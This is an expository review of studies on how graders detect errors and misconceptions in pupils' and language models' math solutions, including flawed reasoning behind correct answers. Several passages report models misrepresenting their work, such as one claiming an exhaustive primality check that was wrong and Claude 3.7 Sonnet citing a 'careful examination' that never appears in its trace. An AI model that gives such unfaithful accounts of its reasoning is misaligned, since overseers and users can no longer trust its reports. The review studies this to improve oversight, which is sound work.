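A grader can be good at detecting errors in a pupil's reasoning without being good at identifying the misconception behind them. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on both tasks. For detection, the models judged whether a pupil's reply in a tutoring conversation contained a mistake. For diagnosis, they had to match each of 220 examples of pupils' algebra errors to one of 55 misconceptions, so guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

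The table gives detection as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores come from MathDial, a set of 2,262 replies, some sound and some mistaken. For diagnosis, the table shows each model's best result from five prompting methods.

| Model | Detection (F1) | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 0.492 | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.473 | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.438 | 54.5% |
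| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 | 33.2% |
| Phi-4 | 0.345 | 47.7% |

Of the five models, Mistral was the best at detecting errors but the worst at diagnosing them. Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, and the two tasks used different kinds of work, which could account for some of the difference. Mistral's diagnosis score also rose from 7.7% to 24.1% when its prompt included five examples, so part of its difficulty may have been with the format of the task. Even so, the results give no reason to assume that a model that detects errors well can also diagnose them.

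Lee and colleagues also found that a test set without sound work can make a grader look better than it is. When they gave the models more of the conversation before each reply, every model's F1 rose on two datasets that contained only mistaken replies. On MathDial, which also includes sound replies, every model's F1 fell because the extra context made the models call more replies mistaken, whether or not they were. On average, the share of replies the models called mistaken rose from 56% to 80%. The models caught more of the real mistakes, but the share of sound replies they recognised fell from 44% to 20%.

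Larger models and specialised training give better diagnoses. Otero (2024) introduced the list of 55 misconceptions to help teachers of roughly nine- to fourteen-year-olds, and reported 83.91% accuracy for language models on it. *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.7% for GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, and 84.4% for a much smaller model trained for the task. These two scores may not be comparable. GPT-5's equals 149 out of 220 and the trained model's equals 27 out of 32, so the trained model may have been tested on fewer examples.

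It is also unclear how much a correct diagnosis helps. Lee and colleagues had language models tutor pupils simulated by another model, then tested each pupil on a new problem. The pupils succeeded 76.6% of the time when the researchers gave the tutor the pupil's actual misconception, 80.8% when they deliberately gave it a wrong one, and 78.5% when they gave it no diagnosis. None of these differences was statistically significant. The tutors may not have used the diagnosis, or the simulated pupils may have recovered with any reasonable teaching, which real pupils might not do.

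One way to check a diagnosis is to see whether it reproduces the pupil's answer. BUGGY did this by running faulty procedures as programs. *Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) does something similar in ordinary language with a method called MISTAKE. One model proposes a misconception that could explain a wrong answer, and another simulates a pupil with that misconception answering the same question. If the two answers match, the method gives the example more weight as training data for both models.

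For example, a pupil might give the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 as 17 instead of 27. The first model suggests that the pupil takes the range to be the largest number, and a simulated pupil with that belief also answers 17. A vaguer diagnosis, such as "does not subtract the smallest number from the largest", fits many wrong answers, so it does little to help the simulated pupil reproduce any particular one.

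MISTAKE improved diagnosis only slightly. Ross and Andreas compared each diagnosis with a list of 2,587 misconceptions, ranked the closest matches, and scored the diagnosis by where the true misconception ranked. First place earned 1, second place 1/2, and so on down to 25th, and lower places earned 0. Training raised a small model's average score from 0.178 to 0.204, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.271 without this training. The check also depends on a model's ability to reason wrongly on request, which is difficult. GPT-4.1 answered 92.4% of the questions correctly, but when told a pupil's misconception, it chose that pupil's wrong answer only 66.3% of the time.

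This kind of check cannot identify a misconception behind a right answer. A simulated pupil who always writes a minus sign would answer −3 to (−8) − (−5), and so would one who understands negative numbers. The best version of MISTAKE discards any simulated pupil who reaches the right answer. Eedi's large public competition on misconceptions likewise asked entrants to explain only wrong answers. Testing a diagnosis when the answer is right would require giving the simulated pupil a different problem.

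### From pupils' explanations to models' traces

The earlier Eedi study also tested error detection on language models' solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled individual solution steps. The grader found 93.5% of the errors when the final answer was wrong but only 83% when it was right. Graders' difficulty with pupils' right answers therefore seems to extend to models' solutions.

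The gap may exist because the right answer misled the grader, or because errors that don't change the answer are harder to see. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the steps the same and changing only the final answer that the grader sees.

Pupils' explanations are also much shorter than most reasoning traces, which gives a grader fewer chances to raise a false alarm. If a grader has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, it would wrongly flag 1% of sound one-step explanations but about 40% of sound 50-step traces. The error rates from Eedi therefore can't predict how many sound traces the same grader would flag.

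The catalogues may not transfer to language models either. Experts compiled them from the errors that children make, and a model could make errors that no child would. The Eedi labels can show whether a grader recognises a familiar wrong rule stated in a sentence, but not how often models use those rules or whether a grader would notice an unfamiliar one.

The labels also don't show how a pupil got the answer. When a pupil picks a wrong option that matches a known misconception and then describes that misconception, the choice and the explanation support each other. When the answer is right, the explanation is the only evidence of the misconception, so a pupil who guessed −3 and wrote down the wrong rule to fill the box would get the same label as one who used that rule.

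## Expert audits of models' correct answers

A full solution to a competition problem gives an expert far more to check than a pupil's sixteen-word explanation. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (final version July 2026), Yuan and colleagues collected 680 solutions, four for each of 170 problems. The problems came from two American school competitions, the AMC and the AIME, and two larger collections, MATH and OlympiadBench. The solutions were written by a version of the small model Qwen3-4B that the researchers had trained by rewarding correct answers, regardless of the steps.

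Four annotators with substantial training in advanced mathematics read the solutions. They discarded five problems, mostly because they could not judge the solutions with confidence. Of this model's 403 solutions with correct answers, they judged 152 (38%) to be flawed.

### Six kinds of flaw

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first reviewed the solutions and drafted a list of flaw types. The list was then refined using the annotators' comments, and the final version has six types.

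| Kind of flaw | Count | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neglected conditions | 34 | Rewrites log(x²) as 2 log x without first restricting x to positive numbers |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the problem asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that it always is |
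| Miracle steps | 21 | Solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writes the correct value, 73, on the next line |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which turns out to be true |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Loses the imaginary part of a number when the problem asks only for the real part |

The counts add up to 131, so they do not cover every solution that the annotators judged flawed. The faults they cover also differ greatly. The claim about n² + n is true and needs one more line of proof, since n² + n is n(n + 1) and one of two consecutive numbers must be even. The derivation that led to −827 cannot be repaired.

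Yuan and colleagues present two solutions to the same problem as correct but flawed, though only one reached the right answer by luck. In the problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the solver has to find where it started. The first model treated each of the three moves as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because any even number of rounds returns a point to where it started. The second model proved that two rounds cancel out and gave the right answer, but then miscalculated one point while checking it.

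Inequalities are especially kind to unproved assumptions. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, turned proofs into questions with short answers. One asks for the largest C such that, for all real a, b and c,

√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C

A solver who assumes that the left side is smallest when a, b and c are equal will set them all to 1/2 and get 3/√2. That is the right answer, but the solver has not shown that unequal values can't give a smaller one.

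Sheng and colleagues used one machine grader to check the final answer and four to check for particular flaws: generalising from special cases, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and arithmetic errors. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all five. On this measure, OpenAI's o1 scored 8% and o3 about 31%. The largest drop for any model, compared with grading its final answers alone, was 65.5 percentage points. The results cover models from the first half of 2025, and grader errors may account for some of the drop. The arithmetic grader agreed with human labels on only 71% of the solutions used to validate it, though the other three flaw graders agreed on at least 91%.

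Yuan and colleagues also tested four stronger models on 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Each stronger model tried each problem once, and the annotators read the solutions. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These were leading models in September 2025 but have since been overtaken. Because of how the problems were selected, these rates can't be used as estimates for ordinary problems. They are imprecise even for similar problems because there were so few solutions, and the 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from about 6% to 31%. The annotators also found o4-mini's solutions so terse that some of the 12 counted as flawed may have left out steps rather than contained wrong ones.

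One of the 32 problems asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude found a = 1/2, b = 1 by trial, tried some other values that failed, and concluded that there was only one pair. That answer is correct, but a few failed trials don't prove it. The proof uses the fact that x + y is at least 2√(xy) for positive x and y, with equality only when x = y. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is at least 32ab, with equality only when 2a = 1, b = 1 and 2a = b. Claude's solution is incomplete, but it may well have found the pair through the trials it wrote down.

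### A grader that misses little and flags too much

Reading solutions is slow, so Yuan and colleagues wanted to replace the annotators with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared its verdicts with the annotators' on 859 correct answers from the small model and a differently trained version of it.

| | Annotators: flawed | Annotators: sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Gemini: flawed** | 295 | 93 |
| **Gemini: sound** | 9 | 462 |

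Gemini caught 97% of the flawed solutions, and 76% of its flags were correct. Cohen's kappa works out to about 0.76. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.90, but that is for detecting sound solutions, and the F1 for detecting flawed ones is 0.85. The paper also reports "very few spurious accusations", which is hard to reconcile with 93 false alarms among Gemini's 388 flags.

As expected, the flags are least reliable where flawed work is rarest.

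| Problem set | Right answers | Flawed, by annotators | Flagged by Gemini | Flags that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME | 71 | 29 (41%) | 36 | 8 (22%) |
| AMC | 236 | 107 (45%) | 122 | 17 (14%) |
| MATH | 316 | 44 (14%) | 94 | 50 (53%) |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 (53%) | 136 | 18 (13%) |

Gemini wrongly flagged 18% of the sound solutions on MATH and 13% to 19% on the other three sets. Using Gemini's flags to estimate how often these models reason badly on MATH would give 30%, about double the annotators' 14%.

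Even these figures may make the grader look somewhat better than it is, because the annotators could consult large language models while they worked and their categories were developed from Gemini's own review.

### When a valid method is the wrong method

A solution can also reach the right answer without showing the skill that the problem was meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls this "solution hacking" and defines it as replacing the targeted reasoning, at an essential step, with a shortcut that experts would not accept. The paper applies three tests. The shortcut must replace a step that the problem is designed to examine. It must bypass the targeted skill, so an unusual but legitimate method does not count. The solution must also fail to establish the answer independently, for instance by showing only that a guess fits some of the problem's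 conditions.

They found five recurring strategies and put everything else in a catch-all category. The table shows each one's share of the hacks their machine graders found in each subject.

| Strategy | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula guessing: assume a formula and check or fit it | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| Answer guessing: propose an answer and check that it fits | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
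| Numerical search: home in on a value by repeated calculation | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Pattern guessing: extend a few cases to a general rule | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Enumeration: try candidates until one works | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Other, such as quietly solving an easier problem | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

For example, one chemistry problem is to identify a thallium salt from its percentage of metal. The model recalled thallium sulphate, calculated that it is 81% metal, which matched the given figure, and stopped without calculating the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). In another solution, a model listed the first few terms of a sequence, 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, guessed that they came from multiples of the golden ratio, and checked the guess against the terms it already had.

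The main mathematical example is much less convincing. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues object that this shows only that the candidate matches the product. But matching the product proves the answer, because a whole number has exactly one factorisation into primes.

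This solution therefore does not meet the third test for a hack, provided that the model did the primality tests and multiplications correctly. The problem-setter may have wanted something more elegant than a search, but the solution contains no invalid step. The model also described the search openly, so nothing in the trace suggests that the answer came from somewhere else.

Ren and colleagues argue that hacking is distinct from making errors in individual steps, and they tested this with a grader that checks only for step errors. It flagged 85% of 109 solutions with correct answers classed as hacks and 53% of 117 classed as clean. The grader is too strict to tell the two groups apart, but the higher rate among hacks suggests that many of them also contain a step that doesn't follow, so the two problems overlap more than their argument implies.

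### Rates by difficulty and by model

To measure hacking on a larger scale, Ren and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 vote on each solution. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to contest problems and 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. Part of this rise occurs because the two harder groups include solutions by weak models that the easy group leaves out. For only the strongest version from each developer, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

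All these rates include hack verdicts on wrong answers, even though a hack by definition requires a correct answer. The last column of the next table counts only correct answers, for the contest problems and Humanity's Last Exam combined.

| Model | Answers right | Hacks among all solutions | Hacks among right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
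| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 22.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 20.5% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 35.7% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that the share of right answers that are hacked rises steeply as models get weaker. This fits the bottom two rows better than the rest. GPT-5.2 got fewer than half as many answers right as GPT-5.5, but their shares are similar. GPT-4.1's share of 44.1% is based on only about 30 right answers.

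The voting rules also favour the three models on the panel. No model votes on its own solutions, so two graders judge a panel model's solutions and must both agree, while three graders judge every other model's solutions and only two need to agree. This may partly explain Gemini's 8.2%, the lowest figure in the last column. For comparisons between versions, Ren and colleagues instead used one outside grader for each model family. Hacking fell from 49.5% to 37.0% of solutions between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 and 3.1. Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8.

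### How far to trust the panel

To check the automated panel, Ren and colleagues asked experts with PhDs to label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. One expert labelled each solution without seeing the panel's verdict and later reviewed the label. The published error counts cover 293 of the solutions. The panel caught 63 of 103 hacks (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (17%). These counts give a kappa of about 0.45 for agreement between the panel and the experts.

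Yuan and colleagues' grader also flagged 17% of sound work, so the two graders differ almost entirely in how much they miss. It missed 3% of flawed solutions, while Ren and colleagues' panel missed 39% of hacks. Several differences between the studies could explain this gap. Yuan and colleagues gave Gemini the reference answer and asked it to look for any error or imprecision. Ren and colleagues' panel had no reference answer and had to work out which skill each problem tested before deciding whether the solver had used it.

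In the second task, the graders also had to judge solutions from models at their own level. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The machine grader accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. Harder subjects account for part of the gap, since the panel caught 76% of hacks in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry. Even in mathematics, its rate was well below 97%.

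Agreement between the machine graders does not show that either is right. Gemini and Claude agreed at a kappa of 0.81 on one sample of 300 solutions, but neither exceeded 0.53 against the experts on the labels used to refine the instructions. Two graders trained on similar text may both accept a derivation that looks plausible but is wrong.

Only one expert labeled each solution, so it is unknown how often a second would have disagreed, and some of the panel's apparent errors may be mistakes by the expert. The experts marked some cases as borderline. They also found that about 3% of the problems had a wrong reference answer or conditions that were impossible to satisfy.

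#### Are the rates lower bounds?

Because the panel missed more hacks than it wrongly flagged, Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds. Whether that follows depends on how common hacks are. If a share p of solutions are hacks, the panel will flag

0.61p + 0.17(1 − p)

The panel undercounts hacks only when they make up more than about 30% of solutions. It undercounted in the labelled sample, where 35% were hacks, but the researchers had deliberately filled that sample with solutions that an earlier grader had flagged. If only 10% of solutions were hacks, the panel would flag 21% at the same error rates.

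However, the panel's false-alarm rate must have been lower on the easy problems. It flagged only 2.2% of those solutions, so it can't have wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones, and its false-alarm rate there must have been about 2% or less. The share of hacks it missed on those problems is unknown because there are no expert labels for them. Without both rates, we can't tell whether the 2.2% is too high or too low.

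Ren and colleagues have a better argument about hard problems. They calculated the share of solutions that the experts called hacks, separately for those the earlier grader had flagged and those it had passed. They then weighted the two shares by how often the grader flags ordinary solutions, to correct for the deliberately chosen sample. For the three strongest models, this raised the estimated rate of hacks from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry.

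Those increases depend on hacks that experts found among solutions the grader had passed, and each solution was labeled by only one expert. In chemistry, the experts called 30% of the passed solutions hacks, but they and the grader agreed little more than chance would predict (kappa 0.16). If the experts were right, the true hack rate is much higher than the grader's, but much of the increase disappears if they were too strict. Having a second expert label each solution would help to determine which is the case. The correction also covers right and wrong answers together, so it does not establish that the figures for right answers are too low.

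### Categories built for wrong answers

Newman and Radatz developed their schemes to explain pupils' errors, and researchers who adapt student schemes to models also tend to focus on wrong answers. Yang and Li (2026), in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, started from seven categories that Zehetmeier and colleagues devised for programming students. They kept the five that lead to wrong answers: slips, gaps in knowledge, misconceptions, choosing the wrong procedure, and failing to see how the parts of a problem interact. They dropped the other two because those describe poor but essentially correct work.

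In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) built 21 classes of error by reading a model's solutions to 583 problems it had got wrong. In the largest class, with 77 cases, the model applied a theorem without meeting its conditions or mishandled its conclusion. The largest class in Yuan and colleagues' list is similar, with 34 solutions in which the model ignored a condition that happened to hold. The same mistake can fall into either list, depending on whether the problem satisfies the condition the model ignored.

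"Numerical coincidence" and "outcome irrelevance" have no such counterpart because they describe why an error left the final answer correct, rather than the error itself. Yoshida and colleagues' scheme classifies a lost minus sign as an algebraic error whatever happens next, but Yuan and colleagues' scheme classifies it as outcome irrelevance if the problem asks for an absolute value. A scheme designed for student errors can therefore still label the faulty step in a solution with a correct answer, but it needs a second label for why the answer was still correct.

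Models can also do roughly the reverse of a miracle step. In 37 of the solutions that Yoshida and colleagues studied, the model derived the right conclusion and then gave a different, wrong value as its final answer. As with miracle steps, the final answer does not follow from the written derivation, but an audit limited to correct answers will miss these cases.

Graders are also less reliable at choosing a category than at noticing that something is wrong. In a small test by Yang and Li, GPT-5 wrote 100 wrong answers, each meant to show a particular class of error. A human author judged that 18 of them missed the intended class, while GPT-5 judged that only 8 did. In the hacking study, the earlier grader and the expert chose the same strategy for only 48% of the 67 solutions that both had flagged, a kappa of 0.21. The shares of each strategy in the table above are therefore uncertain.

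### Careless steps and misreported work

Few of these flaws suggest that the model reached its answer in a way it did not write down. Of the 131 flaws that Yuan and colleagues sorted, 49 were neglected conditions or outcome irrelevance, which are mostly carelessness. Another 39 came from generalizing from a few cases, such as stating a rule after testing three, or from assuming a special case, such as an equilateral triangle. A model that does either has probably shown the reader where its conclusion came from, and in most of these 39, the fault is that it stopped before proving its guess.

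The 21 miracle steps are the best candidates for unfaithful reasoning, because the correct value appears where the written steps lead to a different one. The small model could also often answer these problems without writing any steps. Still, annotators applied the label generously. In one example, the model had to find two functions that satisfy an equation. It tried two simple pairs that failed, then tried f(n) = n with g(n) = 1, which is correct. Yuan and colleagues call this a miracle step because no derivation led to the pair. But a constant function is a natural next try, so the model may have found the answer as written, by trying simple functions until one worked.

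The remaining 22 flaws, the coincidences, may or may not indicate unfaithful reasoning, depending on how likely the faulty method was to give the right answer. Confusing moves with rounds always gives the right answer on the reflection problem. On the AIME, where the answer can be any whole number up to 999, a faulty method would rarely do so.

An earlier audit looked specifically for "unfaithful illogical shortcuts", which are clearly illogical steps that the model never acknowledges. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, leaving out problems with easily guessed answers. They kept only the solutions with correct answers, had a model identify the steps each argument depended on, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet eight yes-or-no questions about each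 of those steps. They then reviewed by hand every solution that met all the criteria for a shortcut.

One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1, tried one set of values for n = 2 that didn't work, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The conclusion is right, but the trace contains no such examination. A proof would show that any solution for n of 2 or more leads to a smaller one, which is impossible because positive whole numbers can't keep getting smaller forever. For n of 3 or more, a, b and c must all be even, so halving them gives a smaller solution. For n = 2, they must all be multiples of 3, so dividing them by 3 gives a smaller solution.

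Arcuschin and colleagues count such steps as unfaithful partly because the same model, asked about the step in a fresh conversation, correctly labelled it invalid. That is weak evidence on its own, since pupils also spot mistakes on rereading that they missed while writing. The mention of a careful examination is stronger evidence, because no such examination appears in the solution. The model may still have reached its answer as the rest of the trace suggests, by trying two cases and guessing.

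Memory of the answers cannot explain all of these shortcuts. When Arcuschin and colleagues ran the test on the 2024 Putnam exam, which took place after the models' training data ended, manual review confirmed 14 of 17 flagged cases. On problems where the models had taken a shortcut, 65% of their new attempts also contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. For each of the three developers tested, the models with extended reasoning took fewer shortcuts than the ordinary version.

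How the model describes its own work therefore matters more than the type of shortcut it takes. In the hacking study, a model working out the shape of a hanging elastic rope got stuck, wrote "let's recall known fact", named the right curve, and remarked that it had seen this before. The solution deserves few marks for physics, but the model disclosed where the answer came from. In contrast, the false claim of an exhaustive primality check would mislead a reader who believed it, because the model had either not done the check or got it wrong.

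## Changing the problem so that a wrong method fails

When a solution contains an invalid step but reaches the right answer, rereading it often doesn't show how the solver got there, but giving the solver a new problem sometimes does. BUGGY diagnosed pupils by running faulty procedures as programs, and a researcher can use the same approach with a language model. The researcher writes the suspected wrong method as a program, finds a problem on which it and the valid method give different answers, and asks the model to solve that problem.

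Take the rule from the Eedi data, "subtract the sizes, then write a minus", which gives −3 for both (−8) − (−5) and (−5) − (−8), although the second answer should be 3. Bayes' rule shows how much more the second problem reveals:

P(wrong rule | answer) / P(valid | answer) = [P(wrong rule) / P(valid)] × [P(answer | wrong rule) / P(answer | valid)]

Suppose the two methods start out equally likely, and a solver carries out either one correctly 95% of the time. For (−8) − (−5), the answer −3 has a probability of 0.95 under both methods, so the last factor is 1 however many times the solver gives that answer. For (−5) − (−8), −3 has a probability of 0.95 under the wrong rule but at most 0.05 under the valid method, even if every slip produces −3, so the last factor is at least 0.95/0.05 = 19.

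| Evidence so far | Odds, wrong rule to valid | Probability of wrong rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 for (−8) − (−5) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Right answers to ten problems like it | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The same ten, then −3 for (−5) − (−8) | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| The same again, then −7 for (−2) − (−9) | 361 to 1 | 99.7% |

The tie is exact only if both methods have the same slip rate. If users of the wrong rule slipped 10% of the time and users of the valid method 5%, ten right answers would favour the valid method by only 1.7 to 1. The starting odds matter more. If one solver in a hundred used the wrong rule, an answer of −3 to (−5) − (−8) would raise the probability that this solver used it to just 16%. Giving the wrong rule's answer to the second separating problem as well would raise it to 78%. A trace that states the wrong rule is a reason to start from much higher odds.

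### A library of wrong rules

*MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 documented wrong rules, drawn from 67 education research sources, into programs. Each rule comes with a program for the correct method and a generator that produces problems from templates. The 498 templates, some in bare notation and some in words, can produce more than a million problems. For each problem, the library writes out the correct working and the working of a pupil who follows the wrong rule.

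For example, one wrong rule treats √(a² + b²) as a + b. A pupil with this rule evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and gets 13. The same pupil says that walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north from home puts them 11 blocks away, but the straight-line distance is about 8.5 blocks.

Chen and colleagues used such pairs to test nine open models. Each model saw one wrong answer and had to predict the same pupil's answer to another problem.

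| Task | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Solve the problem correctly | 65.7% |
| Predict the pupil's answer, same template | 56.1% |
| The same, with the pupil's working shown | 64.6% |
| Predict the pupil's answer, different template | 40.5% |
| The same, with the pupil's working shown | 46.5% |
| Apply a wrong rule described in words | 32.3% |

Prediction accuracy was 35% on signed numbers, among the hardest topics, and 82% on functions. The figure for correct solving may understate the models' ability. An 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 64% and the far larger gpt-oss-120b scored 65%, so something in the problems or the answer matching may have lowered both scores.

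Models also tend to revert to the right answer when they imitate a pupil. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 tried to reproduce pupils' wrong answers to word problems. It succeeded 40% of the time and gave the correct answer another 33% of the time. With examples in the prompt, those figures rose to 52% and 39%.

A researcher who has the wrong rule as a program can run it to get the exact answer the rule produces, so no model has to predict it. Low prediction scores matter for a tutor that must infer the rule from one mistake, but they aren't evidence of whether models use such rules in their own work.

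The choice of problem still needs checking, because a wrong method can produce the right answer. Chen and colleagues write that their templates include constraints to ensure that the wrong rule has an effect. But one of their printed examples, for a rule that splits |a + b| into |a| + |b|, asks for |x − 2| when x = 10, and the simulated pupil correctly answers 8.

### When several wrong rules fit

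A wrong answer can also have more than one explanation. *Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) starts with a pupil who says that (−2)² is −4. The pupil may have squared 2 and put the minus sign back, or may have multiplied −2 by 2. Reasoning at length about this one answer gives a language model no new information about the pupil.

A carelessly chosen follow-up question may not reveal the pupil's method either. For (−2)³, a pupil who cubes 2 and then puts the minus sign back gets −8, which is the right answer. But (−3)² distinguishes all three methods, because the valid method gives 9, squaring 3 and putting the minus sign back gives −9, and multiplying the base by the exponent gives −6.

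Xu and Yu propose a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, a program uses conformal prediction to list every rule that remains plausible. This method needs a calibration set of past answers for which someone has already identified the true rule. The program scores how poorly each true rule seemed to fit its answer, then sets a cutoff high enough to include most of them. With 99 past answers and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. For a new pupil, the program keeps every rule that scores at or below the cutoff.

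If new pupils resemble the past ones, at least 90% of the resulting sets will contain the true rule. Xu and Yu set a separate cutoff for each topic, so the guarantee holds within each topic. But the guarantee is an average, so a set containing only one rule does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being right.

In the second stage, the program changes one number in the original problem and uses algebra software to check that the remaining rules and the valid method would all give different answers. After the pupil answers, it updates the probability of each rule. Suppose the three explanations of −4 are equally likely, and a pupil departs from their own method 10% of the time, split evenly between the other two answers. If the pupil answers −9 to (−3)², the probability that they put the minus sign back rises from 33% to 90%.

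Nobody knows yet how well this works. Xu and Yu withdrew their performance tables after finding that the script that produced the tables had filled in fixed numbers instead of calculating results, and they have not run their planned classroom study.

Adapting the procedure to solutions that reach a correct answer by a flawed method would take two changes. The procedure currently starts from a wrong answer, so the candidate explanations would have to include the valid method carried out correctly from the start, not just the valid method with a slip. The coverage guarantee would also require a calibration set of model solutions whose actual methods are known. Labeling those solutions from their written traces would assume that the traces are faithful, which is what the procedure is supposed to test.

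### A wrong method for adding numbers

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) applied the logic of separating problems to models' own arithmetic. The study tested three small, older models that had to answer sums such as 147 + 255 immediately, without writing steps. A model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to predict any carry from the columns to the right. The researchers suspected that the models predicted the carry from the next column alone.

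The shortcut of looking only one column ahead usually works. For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so they carry into the hundreds whatever the units are. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, and a solver using the shortcut has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

Baeumel and colleagues calculated that this method should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but they treated all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Nine is the most common sum, produced by 10 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the method should succeed about 95% of the time. Two of the models, Gemma and Mistral, scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. These scores are close to the original figure, but three of the four are clearly above the corrected one, which suggests that the models sometimes took the units into account.

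Better evidence came from five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries. Both models had trouble with the first digit in the two sets where the tens digits added up to 9, and did well on the other three. A general weakness at addition would not produce that difference. The suspected method also correctly predicted that accuracy would fall as the models added more numbers at once, because larger carries make one column of lookahead less reliable.

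### Altered benchmark problems

Researchers seldom know a model's wrong method precisely enough to write it as a program, so many have instead altered existing test problems and looked for a drop in accuracy. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned school word problems into templates so that the numbers and wording could vary. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered harder problems in two ways, with simple changes that left the original method working and hard changes that made it fail. *ReverseMath* (2026) hid one of the numbers in a problem, supplied the original answer and asked for the hidden number, so a memorised answer was no longer enough.

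Accuracy tends to fall on altered problems, but chance is one of several possible causes. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changed only the names or number formats in 677 word problems, for example by writing "5 dollars" for "$5", and counted a "flip" whenever a model solved the original but not the altered version. A model that had a 90% chance of solving each problem, whatever the wording, would still flip on 9% of pairs. To show that the change mattered, a researcher would need to compare the number of flips with the number of pairs where the model solved only the altered version, or repeat each problem many times.

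The altered problem may also be harder. Suppose a pupil finds the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 by halving 3 × 4. The answer, 6, is correct because those two sides meet at a right angle. The method also works for sides 5, 12 and 13. For sides 3, 4 and 6 it gives 6 again, but the true area is about 5.3. Finding that area requires a formula the pupil may never have learned, so even a pupil who knew why the first method worked could fail.

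*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) makes the same point about the hard version of MATH-Perturb, which rules out the original method but also makes the problems more complex. People also can't always judge how hard a problem is for a model. *MATH-Perturb* found that models sometimes solved the hard version after failing the easier versions, though in fewer than 10% of cases.

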